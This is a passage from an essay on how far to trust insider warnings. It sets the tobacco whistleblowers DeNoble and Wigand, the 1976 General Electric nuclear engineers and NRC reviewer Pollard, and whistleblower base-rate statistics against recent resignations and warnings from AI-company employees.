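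Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine* reported that the researchers had concluded nicotine was addictive. DeNoble was more careful in his own account, calling nicotine a "weak reinforcer" in rats, which worked less hard for it than for cocaine, and saying that lever-pressing alone does not make a drug addictive. He also found that the rats' behaviour did not change when he took nicotine away. Scientists then regarded withdrawal symptoms as a classic sign of addiction, so this result helped Philip Morris. His manager called the study "most important for PM and the industry" in a memo, and it was the only one the company encouraged him to publish.

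In 1983, informed scientists could still disagree about whether nicotine was addictive. The company concealed that it was being selective about results, holding back one that pointed towards addiction and favouring one that pointed away from it. The memo and the withdrawn paper together are good evidence of this.

Waxman described DeNoble's study at a press conference on 31 March 1994, before DeNoble had spoken publicly. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported Philip Morris's denial that it had found nicotine addictive or suppressed the results. But the journal's editor confirmed that the company had forced the paper's withdrawal, and the FDA obtained the manuscripts. The central part of DeNoble's account therefore no longer depended on his word by the time he testified to Waxman's subcommittee on 28 April.

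DeNoble could still describe conversations that nobody had written down, which are the most memorable part of his evidence and the hardest to check. He testified that when he presented his work at headquarters, a top executive asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". In November 1983 Shep Pollack, whom DeNoble took to be the president of Philip Morris USA, came to watch the rats and asked whether this meant that nicotine was addicting. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer.

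### What the witnesses added

Kessler credited informants as well as documents. He testified that the FDA's informants "focused us on where to look, on what questions to ask". In the best example, Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former research chief, told the agency to search for patents on a tobacco plant with unusually high nicotine. An FDA librarian found a Brazilian patent, written in Portuguese, that belonged to Brown & Williamson. It covered a plant called Y-1, whose leaves were about 6 per cent nicotine by weight.

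In May 1994 the company's representatives told the FDA that they had not bred tobacco to control nicotine. They admitted in June that they had, after the agency confronted them with evidence that Y-1 had been grown in Brazil and brought to the United States. The FDA learned that the company held 3.5 to 4 million pounds of Y-1 and had used it in about five varieties of cigarette. The patent was public, but the FDA found it only because Wigand tipped it off.

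Kessler treated no informant as reliable until he could corroborate what they told him. Wigand, DeNoble and Mele met that standard, as did William Farone, a former research director at Philip Morris, who explained to the agency how manufacturers controlled nicotine through their choice of leaf and filter design. Much of what these informants offered was help in interpreting the evidence.

The FDA also made progress without leaks or informants, a fact that tends to be left out of the argument over documents and witnesses. In testimony reprinted in the Congressional Record (1995), Alexander Spears of the cigarette maker Lorillard had told Waxman that the levels of tar and nicotine had an "essentially perfect correlation". FDA chemists measured three versions of Merit cigarettes and found that the lightest had the highest concentration of nicotine, 1.99 per cent against 1.46 per cent in the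 regular version. On a visit to Philip Morris's plant in Richmond, Virginia, FDA officials were told that tar and nicotine always came in a ratio of 15 to 1. That evening they worked out that the ratio in one light brand was closer to 10 to 1, and the next day the company conceded the point.

Wigand's own disclosures went well beyond patents. In November 1995 he gave a deposition in Pascagoula for Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry. He accused Sandefur of lying to Congress about nicotine and of opposing work on safer cigarettes. According to The Independent, he said that executives "eliminated all reference to anything that could be discovered" in a liability case about a safer cigarette. In their view, calling one cigarette safer meant admitting that the others were unsafe.

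He also described a dispute over coumarin, a flavouring in the company's pipe tobacco. *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (1996), a *Vanity Fair* profile reposted by Muckraker Farm, recounts that in late 1992 he read a government report that coumarin caused tumours in rats and mice, and wanted it removed. According to his account, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Case Marked by Series of Sound Bites*, Sandefur refused because removing it would hurt sales.

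Television needed a person to tell this story, and Wigand did. CBS had held back his interview for fear of a lawsuit, but broadcast it in February 1996. The transcript on McSpotlight shows that the programme also relied heavily on documents. It cut from Wigand to the cover of a company handbook, drawers of numbered folders, Williams walking down a street and Glantz in his office.

Wigand was easy to attack when he had no documents to support him. A company lawyer predicted in Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says* that cross-examination would expose him as "a master of deceit". Wigand's diary quoted Sandefur as saying that "nicotine is our business", which was evidence of Sandefur's beliefs that Yeaman's memo could not provide. But Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Lawyers Grill Whistle-Blower Over Diary* (1996) reports that Brown & Williamson denied any such conversation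 and called the diary an invention. Its lawyers had not substantiated that claim, although they got Wigand to admit that one date was wrong. The original diary had disappeared. Wigand also said that a colleague in England had faxed scientific papers to his home, but he could not produce them because he had destroyed them.

Another detail in the diary counts against relying on insiders. BAT had paid for extensive research on nicotine in the 1960s and 1970s, but Wigand, who ran research at Brown & Williamson, complained soon after he arrived that the company was keeping earlier studies from him. The work stayed secret until the stolen files came out in 1994. Anyone who had read the documents in Glantz's box knew more about this research than the company's top scientist had.

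### Ammonia and the Vancouver minutes

Two of Wigand's claims appear in both testimony and company documents, so they allow a fairer comparison of the two kinds of evidence than claims that appear in only one.

The first concerns ammonia. Some of the nicotine in smoke is in a chemical form the industry called "free", and adding a base such as ammonia can increase that share. Kessler understood that the body may absorb a drug faster in this form, producing a stronger "kick". Wigand told CBS that ammonia chemistry "allows for nicotine to be more rapidly absorbed in the lung". He had earlier told the FDA in confidence about the use of bases to increase free nicotine.

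The FDA then received a Brown & Williamson handbook from February 1991, *Root Technology*. Kessler recalled that it was probably Wigand who explained that the title was code for ammonia technology. *Root Technology* states that ammonia could release free nicotine from the tobacco blend, and it associates free nicotine with greater impact and satisfaction for the smoker. In this case the witness came first, the document confirmed what he had said, and he then helped the agency understand it.

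An earlier Brown & Williamson note, from January 1980, compares two Philip Morris brands and shows why the idea appealed to a company that wanted to sell light cigarettes.

| Cigarette | Smoke pH | Total nicotine | Free nicotine | Free share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 5.9 | 1.15 mg | 0.33 mg | 28.7% |
| Merit | 6.4 | 0.64 mg | 0.32 mg | 50.0% |

Merit delivered little more than half as much nicotine as Marlboro, but almost exactly the same amount of free nicotine. According to the note, a smoker would in theory get about the same "physiological satisfaction" from either. Someone wrote "sensory impact?" and "pharmacological" next to the word "physiological". Even people inside the company seem to have been unsure whether free nicotine mattered because it changed how the smoke felt or because it affected the brain.

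The industry contested the claim in court. The Associated Press' *Tobacco witness says ammonia just for taste* reports that David Townsend, a researcher at R.J. Reynolds, told the Minnesota jury that ammonia made smoke smoother and gave it a flavour like chocolate. He said it did not raise the pH at the levels in his company's commercial cigarettes. Yet Kessler had seen a Reynolds report, stamped "Secret", that linked free nicotine to Marlboro's growing market share.

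The documents show that companies studied ammonia as a way to make nicotine more effective, and that Brown & Williamson wrote a manual on it. They do not show that ammonia made the cigarettes on sale more addictive, and Wigand's word could not prove it either. That would take experiments. Kessler testified that the FDA had not done its own studies of free nicotine and sales because it needed to know only what the companies intended.

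Wigand also claimed that lawyers had doctored research records. He said that J. Kendrick Wells, a Brown & Williamson lawyer, cut down the minutes of a September 1989 meeting of BAT's scientists in Vancouver, which Wells had not attended. The diary that the company called a fabrication contains the same complaint.

Three versions of those minutes later turned up among papers that Imperial Tobacco, BAT's Canadian company, handed over for a class action in Montreal. *Day 92* (2012), an observer's blog about the trial, gives their lengths as 15, 12 and 3 pages. The later two omit the word "addiction" and a decision to phase out research into how smoking causes disease.

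The drafts are far better evidence than Wigand's memory for whether the minutes were shortened, but they do not show who made the final cuts or why. Wigand addressed those questions in court, testifying that his superiors reprimanded him for bringing up addiction and biological testing, then gave the minutes to Wells to finish. The court also needed him because its rules required someone who had written or received a document to confirm that it was authentic. Imperial's senior scientist, Patrick Dunn, had died, but Wigand had often been on the same circulation lists, so the plaintiffs could use him to put many of the papers in evidence.

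The tobacco cases therefore support only a narrower version of the view that documents outweigh witnesses. Testimony without supporting documents, such as Wigand's account of Sandefur's private remarks, could simply be denied. But several of the most useful documents reached investigators because someone copied them, pointed to them or explained them. One of these people was Williams, an insider who contributed a box of photocopies.

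### The complaint about the 2024 letter

In June 2024, when employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their open letter on the right to warn, Platformer complained that they had offered few details. Its writer sympathised with people who warn of problems that have not happened yet, but found little in the letter about what safe development would look like in practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific allegation in the accompanying *New York Times* article, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this.

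The signatories said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more, and that explanation deserves some weight. DeNoble had signed a lifetime agreement with Philip Morris, and when FDA investigators first contacted him in February 1994, he told them that it bound him. But officials could learn about his experiment from a journal editor and a manuscript while he was still silent. A confidentiality agreement can explain why an insider gives no details, but it doesn't help outsiders judge how serious those details are.

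Kokotajlo's allegation at least resembled Wigand's tip about the patents. It concerned a named product and company, and records of the testing could have settled it. But Kokotajlo took his allegation to a newspaper, whereas Wigand had taken his tip to a federal agency, which searched for the patent and called the company in to explain it.

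## The General Electric engineers and the view that AI insiders offer a disputed forecast

Sceptics of the AI insiders think tobacco is the wrong comparison. Wigand and DeNoble could point to things their employers knew and denied, whereas Coxon told the public what he expected to happen. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, called extinction by software "a completely unsubstantiated claim" from people without the credentials to make it. He added that nobody is surprised when these whistleblowers reveal that big technology companies are unethical and secretive.

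Unlike the seven tobacco executives, the AI companies did not deny the danger. A week after Coxon's resignation, Martindale (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a general slowdown. The head of the chipmaker Nvidia, the US president and the Chinese authorities dismissed the fears. An insider who repeats his former boss's public statements in stronger terms is giving an estimate rather than exposing a secret.

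Sceptics who see AI insiders' warnings as a disputed forecast think the right precedent is General Electric in 1976. Three well-qualified engineers resigned, and the company replied that hundreds of people in the industry believed reactors could run safely. The two sides never settled who was right.

### What the three engineers objected to

Bode's complaint about credentials did not apply to the three General Electric engineers. According to Time's *The San Jose Three*, Richard Hubbard had designed control rooms, Gregory Minor had been responsible for many of the safety and control systems, and Dale Bridenbaugh had headed an industry group that reviewed containment safety devices. Minor had worked for the company for sixteen years. The three resigned on 2 February. Their expertise did not settle the argument, because the people who contradicted them were also experts.

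Minor traced his doubts to a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling. "I thought we had built in overkill," Minor told reporters. But he and his colleagues were also upset by India's test of an atomic bomb and by American plans to sell reactors to Israel, Egypt and South Africa. Someone could accept all their concerns about reactor safety without sharing their views on exports.

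Bridenbaugh's main objection was much more specific. He had been working on the Mark I, the containment around General Electric's early reactors. Its pipes lead from the space around the reactor to a doughnut-shaped chamber partly filled with water. If a cooling pipe breaks, steam rushes into the water and condenses, so the containment can be smaller than one that has to hold all the steam.

General Electric had based the Mark I on tests from 1958 to 1962. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation Report Mark I Containment Long-Term Program* (1980) describes how the company tested a newer containment with better instruments between 1972 and 1974 and discovered forces that the earlier tests had missed and the Mark I's designers had left out. Steam would first drive air into the pool, and the air would throw a slug of water up against the structures above. Tests abroad showed that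 condensing steam could then make the pressure in the pool oscillate.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, already knew this. In February and April 1975 it wrote to every utility with a Mark I, asking whether the containment could withstand these forces. Sandford, executive vice-president of an Iowa utility, replied that his company's could, and that its plant could keep running "unmodified". Bridenbaugh thought the utilities were not taking the problem seriously enough. In an interview published by Today, he recalled wanting some of the plants shut down until the analysis was complete. He said General Electric and the utilities refused, "so I left".

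By the time he resigned, everyone involved agreed that the designers had left out some of the forces. They disagreed about whether the reactors should keep running while engineers worked out how much the omission mattered.

It is unclear how hard the three had pressed their case inside the company. A General Electric spokesman told *Time* that they had never raised "any broad concern about their work or about nuclear power". *In Memoriam*, an obituary by the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group that worked with Bridenbaugh, says he had tried to persuade the company, the NRC and the reactors' operators to act. The accounts could both be true, since a manager can complain about one containment without raising a broad concern about nuclear power.

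### Robert Pollard and Indian Point

Robert Pollard resigned from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on 13 January, three weeks before the engineers left General Electric. He had been coordinating the agency's review of Indian Point 3, a reactor north of New York City. According to the NRC's *NRC Investigates Employee's Allegations* (1976), its chairman, William Anders, learned of the resignation from Mike Wallace of CBS during a filmed interview. Pollard had handed in his notice a few minutes earlier.

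Time's *Weighing the Evidence* quoted his description of the Indian Point plants as "an accident waiting to happen". Charles Luce, chairman of the company that owned the site, answered that the site had run for twelve years without harming the public.

Pollard set out his evidence in an internal paper the following month. Pipes that pass through a containment wall need valves to stop radioactive material from escaping, and federal rules called for these valves to be locked shut or to close automatically. Some valves at Indian Point 3 depended on an operator to close them. Pollard (1976) writes in *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process* that he asked the agency's specialists why they had accepted this. They told him that they knew the design did not meet the rules, that it was no different from those of other licensed plants, and that it was too late to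 require changes.

He also reported that many valves inside the containment could be submerged after an accident and stop working. His most serious complaint was that the cables and controls for backup equipment were so close to those of the main equipment that one failure could disable both, as the fire at Browns Ferry had just shown. He saw no adequate basis for ruling out a very serious accident at Indian Point "other than sheer good luck".

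Unlike the General Electric engineers, Pollard reported what the specialists had told him, which investigators could check by questioning those colleagues and reading the agency's files. The sceptics' precedent therefore includes at least one insider who alleged a fact his employer had not publicised, although his conclusion about the danger was still a judgement.

### The hearing and the reply that nothing was new

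All four engineers were due to appear on 18 February before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Its chairman, Senator John Pastore, had promoted nuclear power for two decades, but even he was nervous. Nader quotes him telling the Senate two months earlier that after one major accident "We would close down the whole caboodle." Bridenbaugh told the committee that many American plants did not meet federal safety standards and should close, according to the Michigan Daily's *Scientists slam nuclear plants* (1976).

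The three former General Electric men submitted 727 pages of testimony. Anders asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of specialists that reviewed every reactor licence, whether the men and Pollard had told it anything new. The panel divided the claims among five working groups. At one group's meeting on 25 March, Gail Ross, who managed licensing for General Electric's operating plants, said that efforts to discredit the industry had not produced "a single new issue". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's transcript, *Working Group No. 4* (1976), also records the company's answers to specific charges.

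One of the engineers' warnings was that, while a plant was running, nobody could detect a crack in the pipes that spread incoming water around the reactor. Ron Engel of General Electric agreed, and said that the company had found cracks in six of the twenty plants it had inspected. But he denied that this was dangerous, arguing that a large break would show up as uneven power across the core, that the pipes had all stayed in place, and that the company had tested a repair.

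A second charge concerned the emergency sprays that cool the core after a pipe breaks. Tests in Sweden in 1974 had shown that steam could narrow the cone of water from a nozzle. The engineers complained that General Electric had measured its sprays' coverage of the core only in cold tests. Pat Marriott, the manager responsible, confirmed that the full-scale measurements used air at room temperature. He said that when the company tested single nozzles in steam, some sprays narrowed noticeably and others hardly at all, but that the sprays overlapped enough to make up for it. Marriott also acknowledged that the concern was new to the advisory panel, although Ross had said at the same meeting that there was nothing new.

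The panel had described the engineers' points as not new "for the most part", and Congress asked about the qualification. The panel's chairman listed six exceptions in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony* (Moeller, 1976), including the spray tests, the need to update the simulators used to train operators, and the idea of standardising control rooms to reduce human error. The NRC's staff had already considered four of the six, including the simulators, and decided they were not a problem. The panel had never received the minutes of a 1974 discussion between the staff and General Electric about the spray.

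These gaps were small, and Moeller remained confident in the staff's work. But the panel was supposed to be an independent check on the regulator, and it learned of the gaps only after four people had resigned.

The panel also checked a line in Pollard's report that quoted a document in the agency's files as recording that some panel members were "appalled" by the electrical layout at Indian Point 2 in 1970. Moeller could not find that word in the minutes, but he confirmed that the members had been dissatisfied and that the plant's owner had then made several changes.

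In a letter to a congressman on 31 March, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1976) repeated that Pollard's technical points "are not new" and concluded that it was adequately considering the other engineers' concerns through the regulatory process. It said it would close an unsafe plant, and cited as proof its refusal to let Indian Point 1 run until the owner had finished safety improvements.

"Not new" is a good answer to a charge of concealment but a poor one to Pollard's complaint that the agency knew about the defects and licensed the plant anyway. Sceptics about AI make a similar mistake when they treat the lack of revelations as a reason not to worry. A familiar danger may still be serious, so the argument has to be about how likely it is and what anyone is doing about it.

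Better documents existed than the ones the four engineers brought. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, has published internal memos from the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. In September 1972 Steven Hanauer, one of the commission's safety officials, recommended that the United States stop licensing containments that rely on a pool of water, as the Mark I does. His superior, Joseph Hendrie, essentially agreed but rejected the proposal because it "could well mean the end of nuclear power". Those two memos resemble the internal documents in the tobacco archive. A dispute can look like a pure difference of opinion because the relevant documents are not yet public.

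### The Creative Initiative Foundation

The industry's defenders also had reason to discount the three General Electric engineers because all three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian organisation that tried to strengthen human relationships and instil a reverence for life. A former member told Time that its members had "a fervor about changing the world for the better". James Burch, who helped the engineers plan their announcement, was also a member. Some scientists suspected that the timing of the announcement was political. Bridenbaugh admitted that the foundation's classes and discussions might have "sensitized" him and his colleagues to the hazards.

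The three managers' membership helps explain why they resigned on the same day and went straight into a campaign, but it has no bearing on whether a slug of water could damage a containment. The General Electric staff who answered them also had personal reasons to believe what they did, including their salaries.

Agreement among three engineers is much stronger evidence if they reached their conclusion separately than if they are friends who reached it together, in a group that encouraged them to see their work as a moral question. The three General Electric resignations should therefore probably count for little more than one well-informed opinion, at least on the general question of whether society should use nuclear power. The same is true of AI researchers who have worked out their fears together.

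### Proposition 15 and the law that passed instead

Proposition 15 would have presented California's nuclear industry with a series of deadlines.

| Time after the vote | Condition | Consequence of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Full compensation for accident victims, without the federal limit of $560 million | No new plants; existing plants held to 60 per cent of licensed power |
| 3 years | The legislature finds that the safety standards can reasonably be met | No new plants; existing plants held to 60 per cent |
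| 5 years | Two-thirds of the legislature confirms that safety systems and waste storage work | Existing plants cut by a further 10 per cent a year |

Opponents had the better argument when they called these requirements a disguised shutdown rather than the safeguards supporters claimed they were. Only Congress could repeal the liability limit, and it had voted overwhelmingly the previous December to extend the law. The legislature would also have had to find that there was no reasonable chance of waste escaping through earthquakes, theft, war or even "governmental or social instabilities". Nobody could honestly promise that for material that stays dangerous for many thousands of years. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* calculated that full use of the measure's penalties would have ended nuclear power in the state by June 1987.

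Utilities and manufacturers had about $7 million to spend against Proposition 15, and its supporters had about $1 million. The measure lost on 8 June by 67.5 per cent to 32.5, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)*. Pacific Gas and Electric, the state's largest utility, concluded in *California's Proposition 15* that voters had found the measure too drastic and that the campaign for it had been badly managed.

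The three laws that the legislature had passed on 2 June looked much milder. They exempted existing plants, and one of them only ordered a study of building reactors underground. The other two barred new plants until the federal government had approved a means of disposing of high-level waste and, for plants that needed it, a technology for reprocessing used fuel. Neither approval was close, and California stopped building new plants even though voters had refused by two to one to risk a halt to nuclear power.

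Pacific Gas and Electric challenged the waste law, and in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld it. The Court held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of reactors, but that a state may refuse new plants for economic reasons. It accepted California's argument that a plant with nowhere to send its waste could become a costly burden. The law therefore survived because the state defended it on economic grounds, not on the safety grounds for which the engineers had resigned. Proposition 15 dealt openly with safety systems and would probably have failed the same test.

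The conditions have lasted. The Attorney General of California's *Nuclear Power* (2015) describes them as still applying to any new plant, and the Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium* reports the defeat of a more recent bill, AB 2647, that threatened them. Bridenbaugh's obituary claims that the campaign for Proposition 15 "resulted in" the statute, and the threat of that measure, which was much harsher, may well have pushed legislators to act.

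### Whether events bore the engineers out

The Mark I is the fairest test because Bridenbaugh had been precise about it. In December 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the containments could still withstand about twice the most probable forces and that the plants could run. But the containments no longer had the safety margin that federal regulations required, so the agency granted the plants exemptions for about two years. The utilities then had to carry out a long programme of tests and modifications to restore the original margins.

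Bridenbaugh was therefore right that these plants did not meet a federal standard, though he had not discovered the problem. Events gave less support to his demand that some of them close during the work, because they kept running and none had the accident he feared.

Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was a different kind of reactor from a different manufacturer. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and little radiation escaped. The accident did not show whether the Mark I was safe, and it was nothing like the danger to "all life on this planet" in Minor's letter.

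But the accident did support the engineers' less dramatic complaints about human error. The presidential commission that investigated it criticised the operators' training and the layout of the control room, and found that their simulator could not reproduce the conditions they had faced. Three years earlier, the engineers had said that simulators needed updating, and the NRC's staff had dismissed the point. The commission's report was described at a U.S. congressional hearing as a "striking indictment" of the industry and the regulator. The complaints about human error are the engineers' best claim to vindication, but opponents of nuclear power seldom mention them, probably because the need for better simulators is a reason to run reactors properly rather than close them.

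Fukushima is the more popular example, but a weaker one. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. Five of the plant's six reactors had Mark I containments, and Time's *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted* wrongly reported that the loss of power was "precisely the issue" that had driven Bridenbaugh to resign. He had worried about the sudden forces that follow a broken pipe, as he told ABC News that week (2011).

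Bridenbaugh claimed much less than his admirers did. In an interview published by Today, he said that, as far as he knew, those flaws had been fixed at Fukushima at considerable expense. He thought the earthquake and tsunami had caused the disaster, and that a containment "less forgiving" than some others had made it worse.

He had some support on that last point. Mosk (2011) quotes Harold Denton, who directed reactor regulation at the NRC, telling an industry conference in 1986 that he did not have "the same warm feeling" about General Electric's containments as about larger ones. GE replied in *Mark I Containment Facts and The New York Times* (2011) that its reactors run at about half the pressure of the rival type and so need less room for escaping steam. That is a reasonable answer for a leak, but it barely addresses a plant that goes for days without cooling, where a small containment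 gives the operators less time.

Decades without a catastrophe are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Moeller's panel had proposed a goal for new reactors of less than one chance in a million per year of an accident with serious consequences for the public. At that limit, a country with 100 such reactors would expect one accident in 10,000 years. If the true risk were 100 times greater, it would expect one a century, but the chance of seeing none in 40 years would still be e^−0.4, or about two in three. A regulator who had underestimated the risk by a factor of 100 would therefore probably have seen no accident in his career. Luce's twelve safe years at Indian Point were almost no evidence that the risk was low.

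### The cost of slowing nuclear power

The engineers could have been right about the reactors and still wrong about what to do. Coal-fired power stations kill people through air pollution even when they operate normally. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million such deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. By the same reasoning, a warning that stopped a safe reactor and kept a coal plant open led to deaths that no hearing examined.

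Moeller came close to this argument in 1976, though he still wanted reactors to become safer. He observed that reactors might turn out to be safer than necessary by the standards people applied to comparable technologies, and that the public saw nuclear risks more vividly than those of other energy sources.

The argument that officials should act on an insider's alarm because delay does little harm faces a serious difficulty. Delaying the Challenger launch would have done little harm, but the same is not obviously true of delaying nuclear power, and AI's supporters can argue that a pause would postpone medical discoveries.

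It is much harder to blame those deaths on the three engineers. That would require showing that their warning stopped reactors that utilities would otherwise have built, and that coal took their place. California burned very little coal itself and relied more on oil and gas, although its utilities also bought coal power from neighbouring states. The rising cost of reactors also discouraged utilities everywhere. The coal argument is strong against a worldwide retreat from nuclear power, but it applies only weakly to Bridenbaugh, who wanted some plants to close until engineers had finished a calculation.

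### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

General Electric and the regulator insisted that the reactors were safe, and most others in the engineers' profession seem to have agreed. This opposition made 1976 a dispute between experts. The sceptics observe that AI companies share many of their departing employees' fears. That counts against the comparison with 1976 as well as for it, because when a company's leaders call for a slowdown and its current researchers endorse a former colleague's warning, informed people disagree less about whether there is a danger than about how large it is and what to do about it.

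Bode is unimpressed by the executives' agreement and accuses Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, of exploiting the fear. He may be right about the motive, since a company could benefit from a slowdown that also held back its rivals. But the tobacco industry spent decades denying that its product was harmful because admitting it would have been so damaging, and an AI company that describes its product as a possible threat to humanity exposes itself to some of the same damage.

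The AI forecasts are also harder to examine than the engineers' testimony was. Most of the 727 pages of testimony concerned particular pipes, nozzles and valves, and within weeks a panel of specialists had sorted the claims into five groups and questioned the company about them. The engineers did best on these specific claims. Nobody on the panel tried to assess the claim in Minor's letter that nuclear power endangered all life on the planet, and Coxon's warning is much closer to that claim than to anything Bridenbaugh wrote about the Mark I.

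## The view that the precedents were picked because they were vindicated

The General Electric, Challenger and tobacco cases are famous partly because of how they turned out. Film-makers and historians keep returning to the engineers who opposed a launch that killed seven people, but they have little reason to look for an engineer who opposed a launch that went well. Anyone who judges insiders by the cases that come to mind will therefore overlook most of those whose warnings were not borne out.

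### A hundred invented warnings

Suppose that insiders issue 100 public warnings, and 10 prove right. People remember 9 of those 10, because a disaster or a court case followed, but only 1 of the 90 that were wrong. Anyone judging from the 10 remembered warnings would conclude that insiders are right 90 per cent of the time, when the actual rate is 10 per cent. Every remembered story could be accurate and the estimate would still be wrong, because it leaves out the 89 mistaken warnings that people forgot.

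Nobody yet knows how a new resignation will turn out, so the right comparison is with the full hundred. A reader who knows nothing else about it should give it a 10 per cent chance of being right.

That may still change the reader's belief a great deal, even though it sounds dismissive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, also includes how common the danger was to begin with. Suppose the 100 warnings came from 1,000 industrial projects, of which 20 were dangerous.

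| | An insider warns | No insider warns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Safe projects | 90 | 890 | 980 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Before any warning, the chance that a project is dangerous is 20 in 1,000, or 2 per cent. After a warning, it is 10 in 100, or 10 per cent. The chance is five times as high because insiders speak up at half of the dangerous projects but only about 9 per cent of the safe ones. A resignation can therefore be good evidence of danger even if most resignations are false alarms. But a reader who trusted the remembered list would raise their estimate of the danger from 2 per cent to 90 per cent.

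More evidence would change the figure again. If the insider produces a memo of a kind that turns up nine times as often when a warning is right as when it is wrong, the odds of danger rise from 1:9 to 1:1, which raises the chance from 10 to 50 per cent.

Doing this calculation for real warnings requires knowing how often insiders raise the alarm about things that are safe, and that rate cannot be estimated from the famous cases.

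### What the agencies count

Nobody keeps a register of public resignations, but several American agencies count the complaints they receive from insiders, including those that come to nothing.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 comes closest to giving a base rate for one industry. The agency received 261 allegations that year, most of which raised one to three concerns. From 2020 to 2024 it substantiated about 22 per cent of the concerns about reactors, ranging from 18 to 26 per cent a year. For other users of radioactive material, such as fuel factories and hospitals, it substantiated an average of 47 per cent.

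One in five is a respectable rate for people whose employers may call them troublemakers, but few of these concerns resemble Bridenbaugh's. The largest category was discrimination against staff. The companies were reporting on themselves in 48 per cent of the concerns about deliberate or careless rule-breaking. A substantiated concern may involve a falsified record that endangered nobody. The agency also decides which concerns count as substantiated, and Robert Pollard complained that it knew about defects and licensed the plant anyway.

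The Labor Department's figures look much worse for whistleblowers, but they measure how often workers prove retaliation, not how often their original concerns were right. Its Occupational Safety and Health Administration handles complaints from workers who believe an employer punished them for raising a concern. In fiscal 2023 it made 3,649 determinations and found merit in 23 of them, or 0.6 per cent. It dismissed 2,154, 868 ended in settlements, and workers withdrew 562. Under the law that protects nuclear workers, it found merit in 2 of 159 cases over six years.

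OSHA was judging whether the employer had retaliated, so an engineer who was right about a faulty valve can lose because nothing connects the complaint to the dismissal, and one who was wrong can win. The settlements are even harder to interpret, since a company may settle a weak case to save legal costs or a strong one to keep it out of the news.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, rewards people whose tips lead to successful cases. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips and awards to 48 people, or one award for every 560 tips. However, two individuals sent about 12,000 of the tips. Excluding those tips, there was about one award for every 310.

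Even the better figure is a poor measure of how many tips were true. A tipster is paid only if the information is original and leads to a case with penalties above $1 million. One whistleblower saved investigators a great deal of time but received no money because the SEC had not collected any from the offender. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the commission turned down all 24 claims it decided in that quarter, though it is unlikely that all the claimants' tips were false.

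That two people sent 12,000 tips also shows that a base rate depends on how easy it is to complain. Sending another tip takes almost no effort, whereas Coxon gave up a job and a large block of shares. A public resignation probably has better odds of vindication than the average tip, but nobody has measured the difference.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) starts with alleged frauds and examines who exposed them. The researchers narrowed 2,171 shareholder lawsuits against American companies from 1996 to 2004 to 216 alleged frauds at large firms. Employees had exposed 17 per cent of these, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. This supports the claim that insiders often know first. The study cannot show how often employees accuse honest companies, because it excluded cases that courts had dismissed or that companies had settled for small sums.

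Dyck and colleagues also found that the press can credit the wrong person. Sherron Watkins is widely known as the whistleblower at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, but they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with setting off the scandal. Even when the fraud was real, the way a case is remembered may exaggerate what the insider contributed.

### Warnings that did not hold up

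If this view is right, engineer defectors who turned out to be wrong should be hard to find, and they are. Vincent Weldon may be one. Boeing dismissed him in 2006 after a long career as an aerospace engineer. The next year he warned regulators and a television audience that the carbon-composite body of the new 787 would shatter and give off poisonous smoke in crashes that people in an aluminium aircraft would survive.

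The 787 entered service in 2011. In January 2024 an Airbus A350, which also has a largely composite body, struck another aircraft while landing in Tokyo and burned out. All 379 people on board the Airbus escaped. One accident involving a different model does not refute Weldon, but it was the kind of accident in which he expected people to die. Few people now remember his warning. The disputed claims that another Boeing engineer, Sam Salehpour, made about the 787 in 2024 are much better known.

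Árpád Pusztai's warning failed more clearly. In August 1998 he said on British television that rats in his laboratory at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland had stunted growth and weakened immunity after eating genetically modified potatoes. The institute suspended him within days. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the work in 1999 and found it too flawed to support any conclusion. In 2016 the US National Academies found no good evidence that the genetically modified foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones.

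Pusztai worked for a research institute, not a company selling the potatoes, so he is only a partial match for the tobacco scientists. But his employer, like Victor DeNoble's, silenced him over an experiment on rats. Only DeNoble's findings held up, so an employer's harsh reaction is weak evidence that a warning is right.

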